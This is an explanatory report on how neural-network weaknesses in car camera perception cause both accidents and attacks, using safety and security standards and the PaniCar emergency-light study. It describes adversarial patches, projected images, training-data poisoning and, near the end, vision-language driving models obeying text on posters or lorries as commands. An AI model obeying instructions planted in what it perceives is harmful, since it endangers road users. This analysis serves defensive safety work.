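# How a single neural-network weakness in AI perception becomes both a safety hazard and a security exploit, and how to assess the joint risk

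## How camera perception works and how engineers define hazards and threats

Automated vehicles use cameras and deep neural networks to locate the road, read signs and find other road users. A deep neural network (DNN) is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the network by running labelled images through it and adjusting those values until its outputs match the labels. Because the network learns from examples instead of written rules, it can recognise things that are hard to define by rules, such as pedestrians. For the same reason, nobody can inspect the finished network and list the images on which it will fail.

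Such a network can give a wrong answer by accident, for example when low sun washes out the picture, or because somebody placed an object in the scene to cause the error. Engineers treat the accident as a safety problem and the attack as a security problem. *Model-based Safety and Security Co-analysis* (Kolb, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2021) defines safety as the absence of unintended failures and security as the absence of malicious attacks. The car industry has separate standards and risk procedures for each, although the car may make the same wrong movement in both cases.

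### From one camera frame to a movement of the car

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner, 2026) describes the standard design as a pipeline of four stages: sensing, perception, planning and control. The sensing stage produces a frame, which is one image stored as a grid of numbers. In the perception stage, a DNN called the detector converts that grid into a list of objects. Each object has a class (such as car or stop sign), a box marking its location, and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The detector proposes far more boxes than there are objects, so the software removes duplicates and any box that scores below a detection threshold the developers have set. Other networks do semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel as road, pavement, vehicle and so on.

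If the confidence threshold is 0.5 and a pedestrian at dusk scores 0.48, later stages receive no information about that pedestrian. Lowering the threshold to 0.4 would let the pedestrian through, but also more shadows and posters, which may make the car brake unnecessarily. A score of 0.48 does not mean a 48 per cent chance of being right. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* that DNN confidence scores are typically poorly calibrated, and that calibration gets worse on data unlike the training data. The usual formula for the score also assumes a fixed list of classes, but roads contain objects that belong to none of them.

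The tracker then links detections from frame to frame, so that boxes in successive frames become one pedestrian with a position and a speed. Trackers usually wait for several matching detections before they accept a new object, and they keep an object for a few frames after the detections stop. One missed frame therefore often does no harm, but a long run of misses removes the object. Abrecht and colleagues describe an intermediate case, in which an object flickers in and out over a short stretch of video even though the scene hardly changes. The tracker has to work with these unstable detections, as does a fusion component, which combines the camera's results with those of other sensors.

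A tracker can also fail when the detections are good. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi behind an articulated bus. The robotaxi's software had detected the rear half of the bus but tracked only the front half, and the robotaxi drove into the rear.

The planner takes the tracked objects, estimates where they will go, and chooses a path and a speed. Control converts that choice into steering and brake commands. Engineers therefore measure errors at two levels. At the component level, they measure errors in the network's output, such as how many signs it misses. At the system level, they measure errors in what the whole car does.

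### From an insufficiency to a hazard

The terms for tracing an error along this path come from ISO 21448 (International Organization for Standardization [ISO], 2022), a road-vehicle standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). SOTIF concerns cases where nothing in the car is broken but a function is not good enough for the situation.

The standard's model starts with an insufficiency, a shortcoming in the specification or in a component's technical capability that is present all the time. For neural networks, Pavlitska and colleagues define it more narrowly as a property of a trained network that causes errors and negatively affects its use in safety-relevant systems. They work with five such insufficiencies, including lack of robustness. A specific circumstance in the driving scenario, called a triggering condition, activates the insufficiency, and the component then produces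 an output error, which the standard calls an output insufficiency. That error, alone or together with errors from other components, contributes to hazardous behaviour of the vehicle.

Abrecht and colleagues apply the model to a car that has to halt at a stop sign. The detector is brittle, meaning that a small change to the input can cause a large change in its output. In one version of the case, someone has placed an adversarial patch, a printed pattern made to cause an error, in the scene. The patch is the triggering condition, the missed sign is the output error, and the car's failure to stop is the hazardous behaviour. In another version, there is no attacker. The triggering condition is a different type of sign that also orders drivers to stop, which the network fails to recognise because it was not trained on similar signs. Engineers disagree about whether a deliberately placed patch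 belongs in a SOTIF analysis, since ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats from its scope.

Abrecht and colleagues note that misclassifying the unfamiliar sign is not always hazardous. If the network mistakes it for another sign that also orders a stop, the car still stops. Even hazardous behaviour may not lead to harm. ISO 21448 defines a hazard as a potential source of harm caused by the vehicle's hazardous behaviour. Harm occurs only if the behaviour happens in a scenario where it can hurt somebody, such as when there is cross traffic at the junction, and nobody involved regains control in time.

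### How engineers rate a hazard

ISO 26262, the functional safety standard covering malfunctions of a car's electrical and electronic systems, sets out a procedure called hazard analysis and risk assessment (HARA). Engineers begin by defining the item, which is the vehicle function under study. They then list how it could malfunction. A perception function could miss an object, report one that does not exist, or respond too late. They pair each malfunction with an operating situation, such as a city street in daytime, and call the pair a hazardous event. They then give each event three ratings.

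- Severity runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- Exposure runs from E0, extremely unlikely, to E4, highly probable. It rates the situation: how likely a car is to be on such a street in normal use.
- Controllability runs from C0, where the driver can easily avoid the harm, to C3, where doing so is difficult or impossible.

A fixed table converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A for the mildest requirements to D for the strictest. QM (quality management) means ordinary good development practice is enough. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Safety Analysis with Generative AI* (2024) reproduces the table, and four of its rows show the pattern.

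| Severity and exposure | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S3, E4 | B | C | D |
| S2, E4 | A | B | C |
| S1, E4 | QM | A | B |
| S3, E2 | QM | A | B |

In these rows, lowering one factor by one class lowers the result by one step. The engineers then write a safety goal for the event, and the ASIL determines how rigorously they must develop everything that helps meet that goal.

For example, if a driverless car fails to detect a pedestrian crossing a city street, the ratings are S3, E4 and C3, which together give ASIL D.

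The C3 rating in that line is debatable. Pavlitska and colleagues choose C3 for adversarial misclassification because a car at Level 4 of driving automation, which handles its own emergencies, has no driver to fall back on. The simple rating rules in *SAFARI* (2026), a benchmark for language models that assist with HARA, assign C2 when no driver is present, which lowers the rating for the same missed pedestrian from ASIL D to ASIL C. Koopman and Widen call controllability "potentially problematic" for vehicles without a driver, and *Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes that engineers support the rating with recorded evidence from fault-injection tests and from observers.

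In HARA, engineers assume the malfunction occurs and determine how much protection the car needs against it. None of the three factors therefore measures how often the detector misses a pedestrian.

### How engineers rate a threat

Threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) is part of ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity standard that ISO publishes jointly with the engineering association SAE International. TARA consists of seven activities, according to *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026), a guide to the procedure.

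The analysts identify assets, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as objects that have value or contribute to value. For camera perception, Pavlitska and colleagues identify the integrity of the sensor data, the behaviour of the DNN, and the perception outputs. For each asset, the analysts write threat scenarios describing how an attacker could compromise it. They rate the impact of the resulting damage in four categories (safety, financial, operational and privacy) on four levels from negligible to severe. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on vehicle cameras, defines a severe safety impact as life-threatening or fatal injuries, much the same as S3 in a HARA.

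Engineers then work out the attack paths, the sequences of actions that would bring about the scenario, and rate the feasibility of each on four levels from very low to high. Where several paths lead to the same scenario, they can use the highest feasibility among them, which the standard gives as an example. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

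Pavlitska and colleagues give a one-line example using their own verbal levels. A sticker on a vehicle makes the DNN classify the vehicle as empty road. They rate the impact as high because this could cause a crash, and the feasibility as medium because the attacker needs physical proximity, which gives a high risk. They would reduce that risk through physical robustness measures and adversarial training.

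ISO/SAE 21434 does not prescribe how analysts rate the feasibility of an attack, and the choice of method can matter a good deal for perception. One common approach adds up ratings for the time, expertise, knowledge of the component, window of opportunity and equipment an attack requires. Another uses only the attack vector: network, adjacent, local or physical. A sticker fits that scale badly because the attacker touches only an object that the car's camera will film, not the car or its network.

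The two procedures are also hard to merge because exposure is the probability that a driving situation arises, while feasibility describes how easily someone could carry out an attack, without estimating whether anyone will try.

### Which standard covers what

If a car drives past a stop sign because a component in the camera's electronics failed, ISO 26262 applies. ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), the part of that standard that contains HARA, does not address nominal performance, so it does not cover a detector that has no fault but is not good enough.

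ISO 21448 covers that case. It addresses insufficiencies of specification and performance, including those of AI-based algorithms, and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It excludes the faults that ISO 26262 covers, and its table of causes lists ISO/SAE 21434 as the standard for attacks that exploit a vehicle's security vulnerabilities.

ISO/SAE 21434 covers the management of cybersecurity risk in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems from concept to decommissioning. It prescribes no particular technology. Its only normative reference is the part of ISO 26262 that contains HARA, so the two procedures are formally linked, at least from security to safety.

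ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO, 2024), is the newest of the four standards. Published in December 2024 as a "publicly available specification", it tailors or extends ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 for the AI elements of a car, with guidance on data sets, testing, safety arguments and monitoring on the road. It leaves hazard and risk analysis to the other safety standards. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) shows how the work divides in practice. ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, ISO 26262 covers the complete vehicle function and its conventional software, and ISO 21448 also applies if the function uses complex sensors such as cameras. A manufacturer of a camera-based driving system therefore has to apply three safety standards as well as the security standard.

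### How safety and security can interact

Work under one standard can affect work under another. Kolb and colleagues distinguish four possibilities, taken from an earlier survey led by Kriaa. Their classic example is a door, which keeps people from escaping a fire if it is locked and lets a burglar in if it is not.

Conditional dependency means that a safety requirement creates a security requirement, or the reverse. For example, reliable pedestrian detection depends on secure training data, because an attacker who adds manipulated images to the data set can make the network behave incorrectly in particular situations. Testing for ordinary errors would not compensate for a data set that anyone can alter.

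In mutual reinforcement, a measure taken for safety also helps security, or the reverse. Abrecht and colleagues list sensor fusion as a mitigation for both adversarial inputs and flickering detections. If a car overlooks an obstacle only when both its camera and its lidar, a laser-based distance sensor, miss it, then an attacker who defeats the camera still needs the lidar to fail. Likewise, if glare blinds the camera, the car still detects the obstacle as long as the lidar does. This protection is lost if the same cause defeats both sensors.

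Requirements or measures are antagonistic when they conflict, as in the door example. In perception, the usual example is adversarial training, in which developers train the network on adversarial inputs so that it learns to withstand them. Abrecht and colleagues note that this may lower performance on ordinary images or reduce robustness to some natural corruptions. Kolb and colleagues also give a stricter definition of antagonism between two undesirable events, which requires that some shared condition always cause at least one of them. The door meets this definition, but adversarial training does not, because the loss in performance or robustness is a matter of degree and a developer may be able to keep it small.

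Independence is the absence of any interaction. For example, encrypting a car's stored video protects the privacy of the people in it but does not affect whether the detector finds a cyclist in fog. Events A and B are statistically independent if the probability that both occur equals the product of their separate probabilities, P(A and B) = P(A) · P(B). If a camera and a lidar each miss an obstacle once in 100 encounters, and their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is one in 10,000. Analysts often assume independence without checking it. Fault trees and attack trees, the diagrams that trace a system's failure back to basic faults or an attacker's basic steps, treat those faults and steps as independent.

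## How one network weakness leads to both an accident and an attack

Tesla cars with the Autopilot driver-assistance system engaged have repeatedly driven into parked police cars, ambulances and fire engines. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) counted 16 documented incidents and asked whether the emergency vehicles' flashing lights might have contributed by disturbing the Tesla's object detector. The case is useful for studying accidents and attacks together because the lights affect a camera in the same way whether a police officer or an attacker switches them on.

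### What flashing lights do to a car detector

Feldman and colleagues recorded video with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance products. Two of them, a 2023 Tesla Model 3 and a car from an unnamed "manufacturer C", offer Level 2 automation, in which the car steers and sets its speed while the driver supervises. The other five were off-the-shelf Level 1 devices that issue warnings, for example when the car drifts out of its lane. The researchers then ran the recordings through four publicly available detectors (YOLO, SSD, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN) rather than the products' own networks. All four were pre-trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled photographs.

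In the main test, the Tesla's front camera recorded 30 seconds of a white Honda Civic fitted with red and blue emergency lights. The lights were off for the first half, and the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9. Once the lights came on, the scores from YOLO, SSD and Faster R-CNN fluctuated and at times fell below 0.4. In two frames from another Tesla recording, SSD's score was 0.98 with the lights off and 0.03 with them on. Software with a detection threshold of 0.5 would drop the car from its object list in the second frame. SSD's score also fell below 0.4 on footage from the other products and from a smartphone.

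This happens because bright light scatters inside the camera lens and causes flare, which spreads streaks and patches of colour over the image and alters the pixels that show the car. Feldman and colleagues checked the link by comparing the flashing of the lamps with the detectors' confidence. The confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times per second, and a light sensor pointed at the lamps in a laboratory measured the same frequency.

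The size of the effect depended heavily on the lamps. The researchers filmed 14 light patterns, seven from a blue set and seven from a red-and-blue set, and measured how often each detector found the car. With the blue set, Faster R-CNN found it in 90 per cent of frames even at a confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red-and-blue set, its confidence was below 0.4 in 20 per cent of frames. In a separate test with blue, yellow and red lights, the same detector became less stable whatever the colour, and the researchers concluded that colour does not matter. Differences in brightness, flash pattern or camera could explain both results, but the researchers did not isolate which.

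Trackers did not fix the problem. Feldman and colleagues ran three of them on Faster R-CNN's detections, and the confidence signal behaved just as it had without them. However, the recording for this test showed the blue lights, which had caused Faster R-CNN to lose few detections in the pattern test. Repeating the test with the red-and-blue lights would be more informative.

Darkness made the effect worse. Faster R-CNN's lowest score was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in complete darkness, although 0.59 would still pass a threshold of 0.5. Average confidence peaked at 10 metres and was lower at 3 and 30 metres. A car travelling at 108 kilometres per hour covers 30 metres in one second, so the distance test provides little evidence about confidence at the range where a car on a motorway has to start braking.

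### The same lights, by accident and on purpose

In ISO 21448 terms, the lights are the triggering condition and the detector's loss of the car is the output error. Feldman and colleagues describe two ways this condition can arise. In their unintentional threat model, a distracted driver approaches a parked emergency vehicle in the dark with driver assistance engaged. The detector loses the vehicle or finds it too late, and the driver does not react in time. In the intentional model, someone operates emergency lights to make a driver-assistance system fail. The target may be one particular car or any car that passes.

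The researchers compare this with Rowhammer, a defect of computer memory chips in which repeated access to one row of cells can flip bits in neighbouring rows. No attacker created this reliability fault, but other researchers later exploited it to compromise computers and phones. Like Rowhammer, the weakness in the car's perception exists whether or not anyone intends harm, which is the similarity that matters most here. The comparison is weaker for repair, because a chip maker can redesign its memory, but emergency vehicles have to keep flashing their lights, so the repair has to happen in the car.

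Feldman and colleagues reported their findings to the manufacturers and to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The agency answered that it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded appropriately to flashing emergency lights. Tesla answered that "adversarial modifications to the environment" fall outside its bug bounty programme, which rewards people who report security flaws. The detector error is the same in both cases, but NHTSA replied about the accident and Tesla about the attack.

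The study cannot establish that lights caused the Tesla crashes. Feldman and colleagues had no access to Tesla's detector, and they warn that their findings may not apply to it. They say other technical factors also need study, such as why the cars' radar did not detect the parked vehicles, and they find some explanations for this in a Volvo manual. They accept that driver distraction was a primary cause of the crashes.

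### Where NHTSA's inquiry stands

NHTSA's evidence on the 16 crashes, some of which involved road-maintenance vehicles, points more to late detection than to no detection. NHTSA found that forward collision warnings activated immediately before impact in most of the crashes and that automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot gave up control less than one second before the first impact. NHTSA had removed one crash from the set because the struck vehicle was parked out of traffic with no lights on. Because it selected the crashes partly by whether the struck vehicle had its lights on, NHTSA cannot use them to measure how much the lights raise the risk.

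*NHTSA To Tesla* (Loveday, 2021) reports that the regulator asked Tesla why an Autopilot update dealing with emergency lights had not come with a recall. NHTSA then widened its inquiry, and the more advanced stage, called an engineering analysis, ran from 8 June 2022 to 25 April 2024, according to *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (NHTSA, 2024). Before August 2023, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes in which Autopilot had allegedly been in use, and it observed a trend of avoidable crashes involving hazards that an attentive driver would have seen. It concluded that foreseeable driver misuse had played an apparent role in at least 13 crashes with one or more deaths. It closed the analysis because Tesla had recalled every car with Autopilot, about two million vehicles.

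The recall aimed to keep drivers attentive and to reduce confusion about when Autopilot was engaged. It left open whether the detector loses vehicles behind flashing lights. On the day it closed the analysis, the agency opened an investigation into whether the recall was adequate. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024), which describes that investigation, lists 20 crashes and notes that part of the remedy required owners to opt in and could easily be reversed. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 of 2,031,220 cars, or almost 99 per cent, have been remedied. It is unconfirmed whether the agency has since closed the investigation.

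### Five insufficiencies and their two paths

Emergency lights are one of many triggering conditions. To cover the others, engineers need a list of the underlying weaknesses, but the field has not agreed on one. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner chose the list in *Strategy to Increase the Safety of a DNN-based Perception for HAD Systems* (Sämann, Schlicht and Hüger, 2020), where HAD stands for highly automated driving. They preferred it to the lists in ISO documents because its categories translate directly into safety and security risks. The paths to accidents described below come mainly from Sämann and colleagues, and the paths to attacks mainly from Pavlitska and colleagues.

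| Insufficiency | Accidental path | Attacker's path |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of generalization: accuracy falls on data unlike the training data | The car enters a region whose streets look different, or the camera sits at a new angle | Someone places an unfamiliar object in front of the car |
| Lack of robustness: accuracy falls when something disturbs the input | Dust, raindrops or insects cover part of the lens | Someone attaches an adversarial sticker to an object or to the lens |
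| Lack of plausibility: outputs contradict physical laws or common sense | The network reports a pedestrian of impossible size or position | Someone uses unrealistic objects to provoke false detections |
| Lack of efficiency: the network needs too much time or hardware | The result arrives too late for the car to brake | Someone slows the perception software or delays its output |
| Lack of explainability: nobody can establish which features led to an output | Engineers overlook a way in which the network fails | Someone causes errors that investigators cannot trace |

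**Generalization.** The emergency-light case is partly a failure to generalize. Feldman and colleagues found that a large public driving data set lacked images of emergency lights at night, so they added artificial lights to about 27,500 night-time images and retrained three detectors. On videos of real emergency vehicles, Faster R-CNN's average confidence rose from 0.63 to 0.80, which suggests that missing training data was a large part of its problem. The same retraining raised YOLO's confidence only from 0.50 to 0.54 and lowered SSD's from 0.49 to 0.40.

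Flare also disturbs the input, so the case is a robustness problem too. Filtering the flare out of the image did not help YOLO by itself, leaving its average confidence at 0.48, but filtering combined with retraining raised it to 0.71. With this detector, an engineer who classified the problem in only one way and applied only the matching remedy would have gained almost nothing.

A robotaxi accident in San Francisco may also illustrate poor generalization. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes how the vehicle dragged a pedestrian along the street. Its perception software misclassified the situation, and the planner began to pull over when the vehicle should have stayed where it was. A person trapped against a car is presumably rare in training data, but the paper does not trace the error to a specific insufficiency. An attacker could also deliberately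 present the network with an unfamiliar object. Pavlitska and colleagues propose this threat scenario but do not test it.

**Robustness.** Sämann and colleagues list both dirt on the sensor and adversarial stickers as examples of this weakness. The most recent evidence for the accidental path comes from a separate NHTSA inquiry into Tesla's Full Self-Driving system (FSD). In the crashes that NHTSA (2026) reviewed, FSD did not detect common road conditions that impaired its cameras, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, and in each of those FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. The agency raised the inquiry to an engineering analysis in March 2026, and it covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.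 These findings concern the system as a whole, and even the most robust network would fail if the camera captured no usable image.

*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) defines the attacker's input, called an adversarial example, as x̃ = x₀ + Δ, where x₀ is the original input and Δ is a change whose size, measured by a norm, may not exceed a small limit ε. The attack succeeds if the network no longer outputs the correct label y₀ for x̃. It is targeted if the attacker wants one particular wrong label and untargeted if any wrong label will do.

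Under this definition, an accident and an attack differ in where Δ comes from. A raindrop also adds a Δ to the image, but nobody chose it for its effect, whereas an attacker searches all permitted changes for one that works. A network may therefore withstand nearly every raindrop and still fail against an attacker, who needs to find only one harmful change. The constraints are different for a sticker on a real object, which can be conspicuous but has to work from many distances and angles.

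Published experiments cover this path better than any other. Yan and Yin list attacks on traffic sign recognition, vehicle detection, lane segmentation, lidar perception, trajectory prediction, and the software that maps a vehicle's surroundings while locating the vehicle in them. Feldman and colleagues cite earlier work in which physical patches caused undesired reactions in commercial driver-assistance systems.

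**Plausibility.** Sämann and colleagues give the example of a pedestrian detected where physical laws rule one out. They add that modern networks tend to be overconfident, so such a prediction may still pass the detection threshold. The closest parallel on the road is phantom braking, in which a car slows suddenly although nothing blocks its lane. NHTSA investigated complaints of phantom braking in Tesla cars at higher speeds and closed the inquiry, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers.

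According to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026), the agency had around 300 complaints when it began the inquiry in 2022. Tesla issued software updates that year, and reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first part of 2026. This decline fits the judgement of Pavlitska and colleagues that poor plausibility is a smaller problem for safety than for security. However, these accounts do not identify the network as the cause. The car may have detected an object that did not exist, or the planner may have overreacted to a real one in the next lane.

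Experiments support the attack scenario. Feldman and colleagues cite studies in which researchers triggered undesired reactions in commercial driver-assistance systems by projecting images into the scene. A projected figure has no depth and may appear suddenly, and a plausibility check could catch these inconsistencies. Pavlitska and colleagues also describe a hypothetical attacker who places oddly shaped objects in the road, but no experiment supports that version.

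Software that removes flare before detection has little time to run. A camera that records 30 frames per second delivers a new frame every 33 milliseconds, and on one graphics card the Faster R-CNN detector alone took 32. Feldman and colleagues timed four existing flare-removal methods on the same card. Three needed between 70 and 167 milliseconds per image and the fastest needed 19, but all four left the detectors' average confidence below 0.6. The researchers' own filter took 5 milliseconds. The absolute times would differ in a vehicle, because the researchers did not have the processors that car makers use.

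These measurements show a constraint, not an accident. Sämann and colleagues explain that limited hardware affects safety indirectly, by restricting which network a developer can choose and how many backup networks the car can run. The developer may then have to leave out a protection that would have worked.

Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that an attacker could slow perception with flickering lights or other rapid scene changes, but this is doubtful for the type of detector in the PaniCar study, because one pass through such a network takes about the same amount of calculation for any image of a given size. Later steps, such as removing duplicate boxes and tracking, take longer when there are more objects, so a crowded scene seems a likelier cause of delay. The PaniCar study measured lower confidence under flashing lights and did not test whether they slow the detector. Pavlitska and colleagues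 also describe an attacker who delays the transmission of results to the planner, which would be a conventional attack on the car's software or communications and would work equally well with an efficient network.

### Why poor explainability hides errors from both teams

A network's output depends on its input and on the values fixed in training, so it would give the same answers to the same images even if engineers understood every value. Lack of explainability therefore causes no output error. This is hard to reconcile with the definition that Pavlitska and colleagues adopt, under which an insufficiency causes errors. They describe poor explainability as "not directly hazardous".

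Lack of explainability makes errors caused by the other four insufficiencies harder to find. Suppose a test car misses a police car at night. Safety engineers can see that the confidence score fell, but they cannot read from the network whether darkness, flare or the police car's paint was decisive. They may collect more night-time images when the problem was the flare. Security analysts need to know whether someone provoked the error, but an ordinary police light and one used in an attack leave the same low score, so the log cannot show which it was. Pavlitska and colleagues describe this threat as a loss of non-repudiation, the ability to prove afterwards from a record what happened and who was responsible.

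The PaniCar study shows how investigators work around the difficulty. Feldman and colleagues had complete copies of the four detectors, but they linked the detectors' behaviour to the lights by comparing the frequency of the flashing with the frequency of the fluctuations in the confidence score. The match is good evidence that the lights caused the fluctuations. It does not show which visual features of a car the flare destroyed, which an engineer would need to know to predict what other conditions would have the same effect.

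Sämann and colleagues describe a partial remedy called a heatmap, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most for a classification. An expert who saw from a heatmap that a pedestrian detector relies on only part of the body could predict that it will miss people when a parked car hides that part. Safety engineers could use the finding to choose new training images, and security analysts could use it to anticipate an attack. The difficulty of diagnosis is documented, but an attacker relying on it to stay undetected is still hypothetical.

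### Three routes between accidents and attacks

Chance events and deliberate attacks can trigger the same weakness. Emergency lights are the best-documented example, because Feldman and colleagues measured the error using the same lamps that would cause it in either situation. Their experiments support the claim that the lights can cause detector errors by accident. They support the technical feasibility of an attack equally well, because the lamp's effect does not depend on why someone is using it. Feldman and colleagues describe no case of malicious use. Whether either error would make a car crash cannot be determined from detector scores alone.

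The evidence for robustness is broader, but it comes from different systems. Impaired cameras have preceded real crashes, and adversarial patches have worked in experiments. To document the shared route fully, researchers would have to show that the same property of one network explains its failures in both conditions.

An accident or defect report can show attackers what to trigger. The documented precedent is Rowhammer, a fault that flips bits in computer memory. A 2014 study described the flipped bits as disturbance errors, and by 2016 other researchers had published attacks based on them. In driving, news of the Tesla crashes prompted Feldman and colleagues to study emergency lights, and their paper contains a threat model for an attacker. Anyone else could have started from the same news, though it is conjecture that a criminal has done so.

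Regulators cannot avoid the problem by withholding information. NHTSA's published summaries describe the conditions in which FSD has lost track of vehicles ahead. That information is useful to an attacker, but also to anyone deciding whether to trust the system in poor visibility. Secrecy also hinders safety research. Feldman and colleagues could not say whether their explanation applies to the crashes that prompted their study, because the crash footage and detector records were not publicly available.

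In data poisoning, an attacker creates an insufficiency by manipulating training images so that the network fails in a chosen context. Sämann and colleagues distinguish inherited causes of insufficiencies, which come from the basic principles of neural networks, from acquired causes, which come from choices about data, design and training. Poisoning would work through acquired causes.

The attack can also cause accidents if the context the attacker chose occurs naturally. In a hypothetical case, someone alters the training images so that the finished network tends to miss vehicles beside red and blue lights. A routine police stop could then trigger the error months later, with no attacker nearby. Investigators would find an ordinary triggering condition and might conclude that the training set had lacked such images. A safety analysis that looks only for natural causes would miss the tampering,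 as would a security analysis that looks only for an attacker at the scene.

Pavlitska and colleagues argue for the poisoning scenario but do not test it experimentally, and no known accident has happened this way. An unintended result does support the weaker claim that altered training data can worsen a detector without obvious signs. When Feldman and colleagues retrained SSD on a second set of night-time images, with lights added by a generative network, its average confidence on real emergency vehicles fell from 0.49 to 0.31, and the share of detections with confidence above 0.5 fell from 47 to 13 per cent. They were trying to improve the detector and noticed the loss because they tested for this condition, but an attacker would choose one that developers are unlikely to test.

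### When a driving model reads text in the scene

Sämann and colleagues claimed that their five categories comprehensively cover the insufficiencies of neural networks. They had in mind perception networks that convert sensor data into boxes, labels or segmentation maps. A vision-language driving model takes in camera images and written text, such as a passenger's request, and may output a driving decision directly. It can also read words in the images, and if it cannot reliably separate them from its instructions, it may treat a sentence on a poster as a command.

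This can lead to both an accident and an attack. A car might follow a lorry because its rear doors carry the slogan "Follow us to the coast", or an attacker might display a sentence addressed to passing cars. A conventional detector is much less exposed because it only identifies the lorry, and separate software decides how the car should respond.

The model treats text in the scene as a command, an error that does not fit the list easily. The image contains no disturbance, and the model may read every word correctly, so robustness as Yan and Yin define it is not at issue. Turning towards the coast is physically possible, the model need not be slow, and the text may closely resemble the training data. Poor explainability would make the error harder to diagnose but would not cause it.

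The list can be defended in two ways. One is to stretch generalization to cover this failure, on the grounds that training did not teach the model to ignore slogans. The other is to use the broader description of plausibility in Pavlitska and colleagues, which includes violations of common sense as well as of physical laws, because following a lorry on account of its advertising violates common sense. Both readings are possible, but the first would lead developers to add training images and the second to check the output. The fault lies in the connection between text in the scene and the model's instructions, which neither reading identifies.

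A rule that the model must ignore all text outside its instructions would not work either, because drivers have to obey much of what they read on the road, including detour signs and temporary speed limits. The model has to judge who put a text there and whether it applies to this vehicle. A forged detour sign can fool human drivers too. Yang and colleagues list semantic misgrounding, roughly a mismatch between words and the things they refer to, among the failure mechanisms of AI systems that act in the physical world. Misjudged authority is a related but different problem, because a model could understand exactly what a slogan refers to and still be wrong to obey it.

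A sixth category, failure to separate observation from instruction, seems justified for these models, though so far only by argument. One test would be to show a model the same sentence on an official road sign, an advertisement and a handwritten placard in an otherwise unchanged scene, and record whether its driving decision changes in the right cases.

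## The case for separate safety and security analyses

One weakness can lead to both an accident and an attack, but Johnson and Kelly (2019), in *An Assurance Framework for Independent Co-assurance of Safety and Security*, propose that separate teams analyse safety and security and exchange results at agreed points. They call this arrangement independent co-assurance, where assurance means showing, with argument and evidence, that a system is acceptably safe or secure. They accept that the teams cannot ignore each other, because a safety argument that leaves out attackers deserves little confidence. However, they consider methods that merge the two analyses unrealistic for complex systems, and they note that industry had not widely adopted any of them.

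### Why the two teams work differently

Safety engineers can often estimate how frequently something goes wrong. ISO 21448 gives one accident per X kilometres, derived from traffic statistics, as an example of an acceptance criterion. Suppose the target is at most one hazardous error per million kilometres. If errors occur at random at a constant rate λ, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−λd). At the target rate, this probability falls to 5 per cent after about three million kilometres. Driving that far without an error would therefore give engineers 95 per cent confidence that the true rate is below the target, provided the test roads resemble those where customers will drive.

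This calculation provides almost no information about attacks. The test drive probably contains none, and an attacker who finds a working input can use it repeatedly. Security engineers therefore search for weaknesses directly. HORIBA MIRA (2026), an engineering company, lists penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, and fuzz testing, in which they feed it unexpected inputs. These tests can reveal a vulnerability but not how often someone will exploit it. Johnson and Kelly conclude that the uncertainty rules out a single meaningful number for both kinds of risk.

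The teams also differ in skills and staffing. Johnson and Kelly describe safety teams as relatively large and well established, and security teams as small and short of qualified people. This is a practical problem for methods such as SAHARA, which adds security prompts to a structured hazard discussion and needs both groups to take part. Security engineers also have work unrelated to safety, such as protecting a car's stored video, whose theft may matter a great deal without affecting how the car drives.

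Confidentiality is another reason for keeping the analyses separate. Safety certification requires a transparent argument, which Johnson and Kelly warn could give attackers "a clear blueprint of system weaknesses". For a camera system, that argument might list the light conditions in which the detector loses pedestrians. Separate teams can share the fact that a weakness exists while restricting the details of how to exploit it. The restriction can't be complete, because the engineers who repair the detector need those details.

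Finally, security work moves faster than safety work. Johnson and Kelly point out that several major security patches may appear in the time it takes to repeat a combined analysis. In *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues report from a 2024 seminar of industry and university experts that security needs frequent updates, whereas safety engineers traditionally prefer minimal changes.

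This last argument is weaker for neural networks than for ordinary software. A programmer may be able to close a security hole without touching the code that controls braking, but retraining a detector to resist a new adversarial patch changes values throughout the network, which may affect how it responds to ordinary pedestrians. The security team could still work at its own pace, but the safety team would have to test the new network again before its release.

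### What the teams exchange, and when

Johnson and Kelly call their proposal the Safety-Security Assurance Framework. They start with principles that Kelly and two other researchers had earlier drawn from software safety standards, and restate them for security. Under these principles, engineers define security requirements that address the system's vulnerabilities, preserve the intent of those requirements as they break them down into more detailed ones, and show that the software meets them. They also identify and mitigate vulnerabilities that the software's own behaviour introduces. The engineers' confidence that they have done these things has to be proportionate to the software's contribution to the risk.

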